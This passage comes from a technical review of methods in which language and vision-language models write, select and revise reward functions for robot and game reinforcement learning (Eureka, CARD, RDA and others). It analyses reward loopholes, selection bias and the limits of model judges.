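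The reward also depended on things unrelated to the goal. In the simulator's original colours, the robot learned to kneel in 36 per cent of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle to 100. The largest of four CLIP models worked, and the other three gave a success rate of zero. Much stronger models exist now, so the failures with similar postures may be out of date. Rocamonde and colleagues expect that, however good the model is, the reward will still be wrong if the sentence doesn't contain enough information about what the user wants.

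Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, asked for comparisons instead of scores. Their system shows a vision-language model two images from the agent's experience and asks it to describe how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt turns that answer into a choice of the better image, or into "no difference", in which case the system discards the pair. A small neural network r then learns to reproduce the choices, under the assumption that

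P(image 1 beats image 0) = exp(r(s₁)) / (exp(r(s₀)) + exp(r(s₁)))

The network supplies the reward during training. This method did better than CLIP's similarity score on all seven tasks, which included folding cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. CLIP solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. Asking the model to compare images also worked better than asking it to score each one from 0 to 1. When asked for scores in the drawer-opening task, the model scored nearly every image 0, and the network learned to predict 0 everywhere. To make the images easier for the model to judge, Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent in three of the tasks, so that the model saw only the object.

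On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, the model's choices produced a better policy than choices based on the benchmark's own reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't needed to push it. So a hand-written reward can include irrelevant terms that a plain description of the goal leaves out.

### Looking close and making progress

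Rewards based on a single image measure how much the scene looks like the goal. This suits kneeling, where the robot should take up the posture and hold it. In many other tasks, looking more like the goal isn't the same as getting closer to finishing. In DoorKey, the agent may have to walk away from the goal square to fetch the key, which may make the image look less like the final picture. A lander falling much too fast can look the same in a still image as one about to touch down softly.

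A reward that pays at every step for looking close also has the fault that potential-based shaping was designed to fix. It pays the potential itself instead of the change in potential. A craft hovering just above the pad looks almost landed, so it collects almost the full reward at each step for as long as it stays in the air. Code can make the same mistake. For pushing a block to a target, GPT-4 proposed to Venuto and colleagues the reward

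r = (d_initial − d_current) / d_initial

where d is the distance from the block to the target. A block that starts 20 cm away and stops at 5 cm earns 0.75 at every step, even if it never moves again.

*ZeST*, a variant of the CLIP reward described in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023), measures change since the start of the run:

rᵢ = (F(sᵢ) − F(s₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀))

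F and L are CLIP's vectors for images and text, s₀ is the first image, x is the instruction, and x₀ is its opposite, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Subtracting the first image removes whatever stays the same in the scene. But a microwave door left half open keeps producing a reward, and some instructions have no opposite.

Comparisons have a related weakness. Wang and colleagues found that the model's choices were much more accurate when the two images differed a lot in true progress than when they were nearly alike. The learned reward can therefore separate a closed drawer from an open one more reliably than an almost finished task from a finished one. The reward was noisy along expert trajectories, with many dips, and on the sweeping task it didn't peak at the end. The policies still learned from it, so a fairly rough reward can still be useful.

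The methods also differ in how often they call the large model and in what a person can inspect.

| Reward | Calls to the model | What a person can read | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts that read images (Venuto and colleagues) | Several attempts per script, none during training | Every check | Finds the wrong object or accepts a partial result |
| Features with fitted weights (Chen and colleagues) | A few per round of revision | Features and weights | Leaves out a feature that matters |
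| Code evolved from examples (Sapora and colleagues) | About 2,000 per simulated robot | All the code | Separates the examples by an irrelevant difference |
| Similarity of image and text (Rocamonde and colleagues) | One per image during training | Only the prompt | Confuses states that look alike |
| Learned comparisons (Wang and colleagues) | 500 to 20,000 image pairs per task | The prompt and the model's choices | Ranks similar images badly |

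CLIP is small enough to run on every image, but Rocamonde and colleagues still used four graphics processors for rendering and CLIP, and one for the learning algorithm. Venuto and colleagues chose code partly to avoid calling a larger model at every step. Wang and colleagues trained a small network, which also avoids this.

A faulty reward is much easier to repair when it is written as readable code than when it comes from CLIP. If a script counts the key as collected when the agent is only nearby, anyone who reads it can see the mistake and correct it. A programmer can't make the same kind of edit when CLIP fails to tell crossed arms from ordinary standing. Rocamonde and colleagues tried rewording the prompts and adjusting the training settings for the postures that failed, but this didn't help much.

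## Training on candidate rewards and selecting the best

A language model can write both good and bad reward functions from the same prompt, so an obvious approach is to generate many, train an agent on each and keep the one that works best. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm that several later systems try to improve or make more efficient.

### How Eureka searches

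Eureka starts with a description of the task, the part of the environment's source code that computes the observations, and a fitness function F, which gives any trained policy a score. In the published tests, F came from the benchmarks. A search then works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes K = 16 reward functions independently from the same prompt. Each function returns the total reward and also the value of every term in it.
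2. Eureka trains one policy on each function that runs without error.
3. F scores each policy, so candidate R_k gets the score s_k = F(A(R_k)), where A stands for the training process.
4. Eureka takes the function with the highest score in this round and summarises its training in text. The summary lists the fitness score and the value of each reward term at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives the function and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.
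6. After N = 5 rounds, Eureka returns the function with the highest score from any round.

The summary in step 4 helps because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term failed. If a term's value hardly changes during training, the agent probably isn't learning to improve it, and the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or dropping that term. If the success rate stays near zero, the prompt instructs the model to rewrite the whole function. When Ma and colleagues removed the statistics on individual terms and left only the fitness score, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. They also found that two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, so the gain didn't come only from trying more functions.

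A published example, for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, shows what this process can repair and what it can miss. The first version added the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that is highest when the fingers touch the object. The revised code also included a new penalty for fast rotation:

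penalty = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here ω is the object's speed of rotation, and the code subtracts 0.2 times the penalty from the reward. Because the exponent is negative, the penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but only about 0.007 at a speed of 1.5. The term therefore discourages slow rotation much more than fast rotation, the opposite of what its name suggests. The fitness function for this kind of task counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row. It doesn't measure how fast the object spins, so a search doesn't directly select against the mistake.

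Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came from Isaac Gym, a fast robot simulator, and included running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 required two robot hands to do things like stack blocks or open a bottle. The researchers compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the benchmarks' designers. According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

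### Reducing the cost of the search

One search can take N × K = 5 × 16 = 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task and reported the best, so a task could take up to 400 runs before the final evaluation. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. That is manageable in a fast simulator, but 80 training runs on a physical robot would usually be impractical. In *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) identify retraining from scratch for every reward function as an undue burden.

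One way to save training is to reject poor functions before using them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, do this in a system called CARD. It trains a policy on the first reward function and stores some of the resulting trajectories, with a label for success or failure. When the language model revises the function, CARD uses the new version to score the stored trajectories. Ideally, every success should score higher than every failure:

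min over successes of (1/T) Σₜ γᵗrₜ > max over failures of (1/T) Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The sum is divided by T, the length of the trajectory, because runs often end when the agent succeeds, and without the division a long failure could collect more reward than a quick success. In practice, CARD accepts a function that gets most of the ordering right, with a threshold of 0.8. If a function fails the check, CARD skips training and tells the model that the ordering was wrong.

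CARD makes three requests to the language model per task. Sun and colleagues count 96 for Eureka, which includes an initial batch and five rounds of revision. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. It roughly matched or beat Eureka on all 12 tasks, and expert-written rewards on 10. However, a third round of revision made the results considerably worse on two tasks.

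The check can only detect faults that show up in the stored trajectories. For example, if all the stored failures are crashes, the earlier lander reward, under which the craft scores higher by delaying coming to rest, will probably pass. Training on it may then produce a craft that delays until time runs out. Once that failure is stored, CARD can reject later versions with the same fault.

Another way to reduce training time is to stop early on candidates that are doing badly. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which candidate to train as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice of which slot machines to play. It generates a set of reward functions and starts a policy for each, then repeatedly picks one policy, trains it for about a hundredth of a full run and scores it on the task. Early scores can mislead, so ORSO has to keep trying several candidates, but time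 spent on poor ones leaves less for the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared five rules for making this choice. The best rule tracks how far each candidate's scores have fallen short in total, and allocates training to keep these totals about equal. A poor candidate's total grows quickly, so it gets little further training. On six tasks, with enough computing for 15 full training runs, ORSO's task score was 56 per cent higher than the score from fully training one candidate after another. It reached the level of human-written rewards about as fast on one graphics processor as the simpler method did on up to eight. The theoretical guarantee assumes that one candidate has the highest total reward throughout, so it doesn't cover a reward function that leads to slow learning at first but ends up best.

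The weights in a reward function can also be set separately from its structure. In *R∗*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to change parts of a function and an evolutionary search to recombine parts from different functions. To set the weights, the language model writes several programs that vote on which stretches of behaviour are better. The system keeps the labels on which the programs strongly agree and fits the weights to them, so it doesn't have to find good weights only by training on one setting after another. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* makes a similar split, on the grounds that language models are poor at optimising numbers. It also skips candidates that seem redundant.

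Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, try to get more from the same number of training runs. Eureka shows the model only the latest winning function and its statistics, so the model can't learn from earlier attempts. RF-Agent stores every function in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions. To decide what to revise next, it moves down the tree and at each level picks the function with the highest value of

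(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ[√(2 ln(N_parent + 1)/N_child) + v]

Q reflects the best scores found in that branch, and N is the number of times the search has visited a function. The square root is larger for branches the search has rarely tried. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the function could train an expert-level policy. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search explores widely at first and later concentrates on what has worked. The language model may then change a term, adjust the weights, borrow from successful functions elsewhere in the tree, or try something quite different.

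Gao and colleagues gave Eureka and RF-Agent 80 candidates each on seven Isaac Gym tasks. They used a scale on which 0 is the result of training directly on the fitness score and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. The averages depend heavily on the cabinet task, where the raw score was only 0.11 with the expert's reward and 0.04 with the fitness score alone, so a gain of 0.07 adds a full point on the scale. The rows without the cabinet task are averages recalculated from the published scores.

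| Tasks and language model | Eureka | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| Without the cabinet, GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| All seven, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| Without the cabinet, GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent still does better without the cabinet, but the difference is fairly small with the stronger model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the number of training runs. On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, they allowed each method 512 candidates.

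### The fitness score is a second specification

The goal prompt tells the language model what to write, but the fitness score decides which version survives, and the two can disagree.

In the drawn-path example from Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues, following the path makes landing harder, so a search whose success function accepts any landing can favour candidates that ignore the user's instruction. Suppose that 4 of 16 candidates teach the craft to follow the path, and it lands safely in 90 per cent of runs. The other 12 ignore the path, and their craft land safely in 95 per cent. The search will choose one of the 12, even though the other four did what the user asked.

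Several of the fitness functions that Ma and colleagues list have similar gaps. In one task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The fitness function returns 1 when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. In another, the hands must open a bottle, cooperating so that the cap doesn't fall. The fitness function only checks that a distance, apparently between cap and bottle, exceeds 0.03, so a dropped cap could count as success.

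For two of the door tasks, the description and the score seem to conflict. The description of "DoorCloseInward" says that the hands have to open a closed door, and the description of "DoorOpenInward" says that they have to close an open one. The fitness functions require the door handle distance to be below 0.5 in the first task and above 0.5 in the second. If this is the distance between the handles of a double door, the scores match the task names and the descriptions are swapped. A search may still succeed because it keeps the functions that score well, but for the same reason a mistaken score would override a correct description.

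*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to prompt the language model to reconcile the user's description with the expert's success criteria before the search. This could catch the reversed doors, but it would be less useful when the missing requirement is hard to write as code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait, and suggest that a vision-language model or people's preferences could supply the score instead.

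Methods that use less compute also need a score. CARD avoids a detailed fitness function but still needs information about which trajectories succeeded. Li and colleagues have a language model write the programs that compare trajectories, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the reward function and the labels used to tune it.

### What happens when the best of 16 wins

Selecting the highest score also tends to select candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose that a candidate's measured score M is the sum of its true quality Q and an error E:

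M = Q + E

Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the 16 candidates are independent of each other. Then M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent standard normal values is 1.77 on average, so the winner's expected measured score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Its expected true quality, given a measured score m, is

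E[Q | M = m] = m × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = m/2

The winner's expected true quality is therefore only about 1.25. This is still much better than the average candidate's quality of 0, but half of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

The same reward function can produce different policies when training starts from different random numbers, so a candidate's score depends partly on luck. Eureka trains each candidate only once during the search. Under the assumptions above, training each of the 16 candidates five times and averaging the scores would take 80 runs and raise the winner's expected quality from 1.25 to 1.61. Using those 80 runs to train 80 candidates once each would raise it slightly more, to 1.72, but the winner's measured score would then be about 3.43, twice its true quality. Training each candidate once can therefore be reasonable during the search, as long as nobody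 reports the winning score as the result. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward function and reported their average, which removes most of this bias.

New training runs don't help if the error comes from the fitness function. A policy that scores well by holding the spout near the bucket without pouring will score well again. If E stands for this kind of error, the same calculation applies, and testing 80 candidates instead of 16 raises both the expected quality and the expected error, the latter from 1.25 to 1.72.

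The normal distribution may also be too optimistic, because it makes very large errors rare. A loophole can give a useless policy a perfect score. If a few candidates have found a loophole, the search will probably choose one of them, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one will find a loophole. A second measure that isn't used in the selection, such as the amount of water in the bucket, would expose the problem. *R²E* (2026), which divides the search between three roles played by a language model, leaves open how to decide when to stop searching. A rising fitness score isn't enough to decide this, because the error may be rising too.

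### Is Eureka better than human experts?

Ma and colleagues used the same fitness functions to choose Eureka's rewards and to compare them with the experts' rewards. For the running tasks, these functions measure forward speed. Zhang and colleagues note that they do not encourage an upright posture or smooth movement, so an expert who gave up some speed for either would lose the comparison. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness score may not match what people want. In their study, most people preferred a somewhat slower running robot trained with human feedback to the one Eureka had selected.

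Eureka could also train on up to 400 candidates per task, while each expert was represented by one published function. Ma and colleagues don't report how many versions the experts had tried. They had probably tried several, since 92 per cent of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in a survey the paper cites said they designed rewards by trial and error. However, Eureka had to use learning algorithm settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for the experts' rewards, which makes its results more impressive.

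Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the reported share of tasks on which Eureka "outperforms" experts seems to include ties. To calculate the average improvement of 52 per cent, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3, where 0 is the result of training on the fitness score alone and 1 is expert level. The upper limit stops a few huge gains from dominating the average, but the lower limit hides the size of any shortfall below 0.

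Eureka's advantage also depends on the language model. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.63 in Gao and colleagues' tests, well below expert level. On three of the two-handed tasks (putting an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks), it reached less than half the experts' success rate, even with 512 candidates. Gao and colleagues didn't run these tasks with a stronger model.

The results show that, with a strong language model and a fast simulator, a search can find reward functions that do as well as the experts' published ones on most of these tasks, as measured by the benchmarks' own scores. To find out whether Eureka is better than experts at designing rewards, researchers would have to give the experts the same number of training runs and judge both on a measure that neither used to choose its reward.

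## Revising the reward after a model has watched the agent

Eureka revises a reward function using the fitness score and the value of each reward term during training. These numbers cover only what somebody has already chosen to measure. In the earlier package task, if no reward term measures contact, a humanoid that throws the box can produce much the same numbers as one that pushes it, and the language model then gets no sign that the code needs changing.

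Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (RDA) at Meta so the model could also see the behaviour. Unlike VIRAL, RDA scores the recorded behaviour and uses the scores to choose between candidates.

### How Reward Design Agent works

RDA starts with an instruction, an outline of the environment's code that includes the condition for success, and a picture of the scene. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, does all the writing and diagnosis:

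1. It splits the instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. The last subtask is always to meet the success condition.
2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks, plus a large one-off reward for success.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each function. In later rounds, training can start from the best policy so far.
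4. RDA records three runs of each policy. GPT-5 receives images from a run together with the values of the reward terms. For each subtask, it describes what the robot did, including any unintended strategy such as crawling, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with reasons.
5. RDA averages the scores, summarises the recurring faults and keeps the candidate with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask, the one that contributed most to the unintended behaviour. It then revises the winning reward function to produce the next set of candidates.

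Steps 3 to 6 make up a round, and a search has five rounds. If s_kj is the score for subtask j in run k, with K runs and J subtasks, a candidate's average is

s̄ = (1/KJ) Σₖ Σⱼ s_kj

This average replaces Eureka's fitness score, and success is only one of the J subtasks. With seven subtasks, a candidate that does the first six perfectly but never succeeds scores 6/7, or 0.86, while one that always succeeds but gets half marks on the other six scores 4/7, or 0.57, and ranks lower. RDA can therefore favour good technique over finishing the task.

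### From leaning on the box to pushing it

Lee and colleagues publish one round of the package task in detail. The full instruction, which RDA split into seven subtasks, includes putting both of the humanoid's hands behind the box. An early policy crouched and leaned its torso on the box to push it. GPT-5 scored the hand-placement subtask 0.5 because the contact was weak and uneven. It then rewrote the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push.

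The revised code gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two:

r_forward = (1 − exp(−max(v, 0))) × min(c_left, c_right)

Here v is the box's speed towards the target. The code multiplies the reward for closeness to the target in the same way, so a robot that throws the box, or leans on it with its hands elsewhere, earns little for moving it.

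However, the "contact" score doesn't measure contact. The outline of the environment gives the positions of the hands but has no touch sensor, so the code calculates

c = exp(−5d) / (1 + exp(10p))

where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face, and p is the hand's position relative to the middle of the box, measured towards the target. A hand that hovers 2 cm behind the centre of the face scores about 0.89 without touching anything. A palm pressed flat against the face 20 cm to one side scores about 0.36, although people would often push a box 80 cm wide with their hands about that far from the centre.

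In the same example, the robot brought the box very close to the target and then stood pressed against it until time ran out, and the run never counted as a success. GPT-5's report described the placement as not precise enough but didn't identify a likely cause. The first reward function that Lee and colleagues print makes stopping short more rewarding than finishing. Success earns 8 and ends the run. With their discount factor of 0.98, waiting one more step reduces the value of that 8 by about 0.16. A box resting 15 cm from the target earns about 0.23 per step from three of the other terms alone, so the robot does better by waiting. This is the same mistake as the bonus in the lander example. The logged terms have different names from those in the printed function, so the run may come from another candidate. Success on the package task still reached 1.00 by the second round, so at least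 one candidate avoided the problem.

In a second example, GPT-5 did identify this kind of cause. A robot arm had to plug a charger into a socket, but it held the charger in front of the socket without pushing it in. GPT-5 reported that the reward levelled off near the socket, so the arm gained little extra reward by going further. The revised function adds a term that rises steeply over the last few centimetres. If alignment is ignored, moving from 2 cm to 0.5 cm away adds about 0.94 to this term, compared with 0.47 to the original function's distance term.

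### Results on tabletop and humanoid tasks

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 16 tasks, using GPT-5, the same instructions and the same amount of computing for both. They trained with three random seeds per task. To measure instruction alignment, or how closely the behaviour follows the instruction, they had GPT-4.1 rate videos and rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

The methods were close on the 12 tabletop tasks. RDA averaged 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, while Eureka averaged 0.87 for both. Much of RDA's lead in alignment came from two tasks, plugging in a charger and standing a peg upright. RDA did worse than Eureka at inserting a peg into a hole from the side, scoring 0.50 for alignment to Eureka's 0.88.

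The four humanoid tasks show a larger difference in alignment:

| Task | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Deliver the package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Open a door and go through | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Put a basketball in the hoop | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

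The package task is the clearest evidence for RDA. Both methods nearly always got the box to the target, but RDA's policy followed the instruction much better. When RDA's success rate had already reached 1.00, its alignment was still 0.30. Further rounds raised alignment to 0.68, so a search that stopped at full success would have kept the policy in which the robot leaned.

The basketball result is much less convincing. RDA's policies never scored, yet GPT-4.1 gave them the top rating, which is meant for runs that achieve every goal. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Without this task, RDA averages 0.60 and Eureka 0.46, so RDA's lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

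Human-written rewards did far worse on the humanoid tasks. Lee and colleagues give these rewards an average alignment of 0.25 in the text, but their chart and the results for each task give 0.16. The comparison is also harsh on the people who designed the rewards, who had never seen the requirement to push with both hands. The benchmark has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them for this test.

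### How much of the gain comes from the images

To find out which parts of RDA matter, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time on the package and charger tasks. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised average alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of recorded runs raised alignment to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding subtasks, which completes RDA, raised alignment to 0.84 and success to 1.00. Each average covers six training runs, three seeds on each of two tasks, so a single failed run could account for the last change in success. The rise in alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 is too large for one run to explain.

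But that jump comes from more than watching. GPT-5 also receives the reward function and the values of its terms during the run, and Lee and colleagues' prompt tells it to use those values to classify success. In the package example, its evidence for weak hand contact includes a contact score of 0.14 at step 35. The analysis combines images, more detailed numbers and a written diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues report no test with the images removed. If a reward term measures the wrong thing, the diagnosis can repeat the error.

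The final ratings also need an independent check. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of GPT-5 to reduce any bias towards GPT-5's own work, and collected 60 ratings per task. Repeated ratings reduce random variation but can't correct a mistake GPT-4.1 makes every time, as it seems to have done with the basketball. Neither the main comparison nor the appendix includes human ratings.

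Increasing the number of candidates per round from one to eight also raised alignment on the same two tasks, from 0.46 to 0.84. A full search with eight candidates on one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

### Choosing between racing agents

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested images and numbers separately and included human judges. (This is not the Ma who led the work on Eureka.) They wrote rewards for cars in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving simulator. The goal was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to write as a fitness function, so a model chose between the agents.

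In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, and the system trains agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compares the agents in pairs, using matching 15-second clips and the game's data for each frame, and describes how they differ. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent in each pair. The system uses these choices to rank the five agents, and one of the researchers watches the top-ranked agent and writes a comment that guides the next revision.

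To decide which five functions to train, the system checks how well each one agrees with the choices from earlier rounds:

σ = (agreements − disagreements) / number of choices

The idea behind the filter is similar to CARD's check on stored trajectories. Ma and colleagues found that σ needed about 100 choices to predict the better agent reliably. Each round adds only ten, so the filter probably contributed little.

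Ten people who knew the game then judged some of the same pairs from video, without knowing which reward had produced which agent. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 agreed with them.

| Input | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Video only | 63.0% |
| Game data only | 71.5% |
| Video and game data | 74.1% |
| People compared with one another | 78.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so with video alone GPT-4.1 got less than halfway from guessing to the level of agreement among people. People also had only the video, so the model must have missed some of the information in it. Adding video to the game data improved the result by 2.7 percentage points, but with roughly 200 to 300 human judgements in total, a difference that small could be chance.

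GPT-4.1 also rated RDA's policies, using only images. A thrown package is easier to spot than a brief touch between two cars, so the 63 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to those ratings. Newer models may also interpret video better. The figure is still a good reason to want human ratings of RDA's results.

The researchers ran the whole search ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, which was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five agents trained with Sophy's reward.

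| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with a researcher's comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate per round with a researcher's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system with a model's descriptions in place of comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 could choose between agents nearly as well as a person could, but without a person's comments, most searches ended with an agent that broke the limits. One reason may be that the prompt for the replacement comments told the model not to say whether a behaviour was good or bad, so the next revision was based on a description without criticism. A prompt that asked for faults and their causes, as RDA does, might have worked better.

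Much of the difference between good and bad reward functions seems to come from their weights. When Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights of the generated functions, nearly all of them could match the best one's rewards almost perfectly on recorded driving. But this didn't guarantee the same behaviour after training. A car retrained on one adjusted function finished higher and also had more collisions.

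The system also produced agents that raced in reverse and agents that drifted round corners, each from a single search. People confirmed from video that the cars did what the prompts described. Neither behaviour had an established reward or score, and a judge that can watch the agent is most useful in such cases.

### Watching a simulated body walk

*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoVLR, a system that uses video to refine rewards for a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscle-tendon units. MoVLR tries one reward function per round. A planner finds a movement in five or six minutes, which is much faster than training a policy, so a search can have up to 15 rounds. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compares the new video with the best one so far and points out flaws in the better one.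 Qwen2.5-Coder-32B then makes a few small changes to the reward code.

On rough ground, the early rewards gave most weight to height, speed and balance. Later versions shifted weight towards foot placement, hips and knees. A person might tune the reward in a similar order, first keeping the body upright and then correcting its gait. Using one multimodal model both to watch the agent and to write the reward code worked much worse, often because its code was invalid or incomplete.

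Soedarmadji and colleagues compared MoVLR with an adapted version of Eureka, which received text summaries of the movement, and with a version that received four still frames. They matched the number of rounds and other settings. The full video led to longer walks than either alternative on flat, sloping and rough ground, and to smaller errors when the body tilted a bottle or turned a cube. This comparison isolates the effect of video better than RDA's test does. It also suggests that timing matters, since four stills can show posture but very little of a walk's rhythm.

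The evidence that the movement became more natural is weaker. Soedarmadji and colleagues scored walking by the distance covered in ten seconds, which doesn't measure posture, and they report no human ratings. The target speed in the prompt was about 1 metre per second, or roughly 10 metres in that time, but the body covered 2.76 metres on rough ground and 2.25 on a slope. They conclude that MoVLR consistently outperformed human-designed rewards, but in their results it scored slightly below them for walking.

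Soedarmadji and colleagues take several assessments of each movement. They argue that a mistaken criticism does little lasting harm, because it usually leads to a worse movement, which the system then rejects. This works if the mistakes are random, but Gemini also makes the comparison that decides whether to reject the movement. If its judgments consistently favor a stiff, upright walk, its criticisms will push the movement toward that walk and its comparisons will then accept it.

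### What a video leaves out

Some things that matter to a user aren't visible. A video may show a robot's hands on a box but not how hard they press. Soedarmadji and colleagues point out that in a body with hundreds of muscles, different combinations of muscles can produce the same joint movement. Two walks that look identical could therefore strain the body very differently.

Small distances are also difficult to judge. A run of the charger task counts as a success only if the charger is within 5 mm of its final position. Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 0.67 for RDA on this task but an alignment of 1.00, so GPT-4.1 apparently gave full marks to some runs in which the charger wasn't properly inserted.

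The model also misses anything the images don't show. A robot's torso can hide its hands when the camera is behind it. RDA sends 20 images per query to GPT-5, and a humanoid run can last 500 steps. If one query's images are spaced evenly over the whole run, they are about 25 steps apart, and a brief kick could fall between two of them. In the Gran Turismo study, races lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but GPT-4.1 received only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter. If a car drove cleanly at the start and rammed a rival on the last lap, GPT-4.1 would not see the collision.

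Simulator data can fill some of these gaps. A log of contact forces would distinguish a firm push from a hand hovering near the box, and game data did more than video to bring GPT-4.1's choices closer to people's. But a log contains only the quantities someone chose to record, a limitation video was meant to overcome. The two are therefore more useful together. On a physical robot, collecting the force data would require suitable sensors.

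Neither helps with a failure that doesn't occur in the recorded runs. RDA records three runs per candidate. If a policy throws the package in one run out of ten, the chance that all three recordings miss it is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With 30 recordings the chance would fall to about 4 per cent, but this would take ten times as many model calls.

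## Revising the reward with human feedback

A vision-language model that reviews a video has to infer what the user would object to. The user already knows, or at least recognizes it when it appears, so several systems ask a person to watch the trained agent between rounds. Depending on the system, the person writes a comment, supplies an initial reward function, compares pairs of videos, or picks the best and worst of a set.

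### Comments in plain words

In Text2Reward, the user watches a video of the policy after each round of training and writes down what the policy did wrong. The comment goes into the next prompt, the language model rewrites the reward code, and a new policy trains on the revised reward. Xie and colleagues designed this for people who can't program, so the user sees the video and the learning curve but no code.

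People often notice a missing requirement only when an agent violates it. A robot told to open a cabinet might pull on the edge of the door, which could damage both the door and the robot. A user who sees this can reply "use the door handles". When the simulated ant lay down the wrong way up, the feedback was "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". This feedback was easy to turn into code because the simulator records the torso's orientation.

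Xie and colleagues also tried comments on a task that the model's first attempts couldn't reliably solve. A robot arm had to pick up a cube, place it on another and let go without disturbing it. When the model had a worked example to follow in writing the first reward function, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. The rate rose less when the model had started without an example, so comments seem to work better on a reasonable function than on a poor one. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, based only on what an ordinary user would see. But they knew how reward functions work, and a newcomer's comments might be less useful. The experiment also didn't include a version in which the model rewrote the code without comments, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

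In the Gran Turismo study, far more searches produced a valid agent when they used a researcher's comments than when they used a model's descriptions. VIRAL also accepts human feedback, but its paper reports no experiment that isolates the effect of that feedback.

In Eureka, a person's comments can replace the automatic summary of training. Ma and colleagues used comments alone to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the work two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of a humanoid trained on the best reward Eureka had selected automatically. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which ran slightly slower but had a steadier gait. The automatic search had selected for forward speed, so this is good evidence that comments can introduce a preference that the fitness score leaves out. But everyone judged the same two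 videos, so the result doesn't show how often another person's comments would produce an equally good runner.

### Starting from a person's reward function

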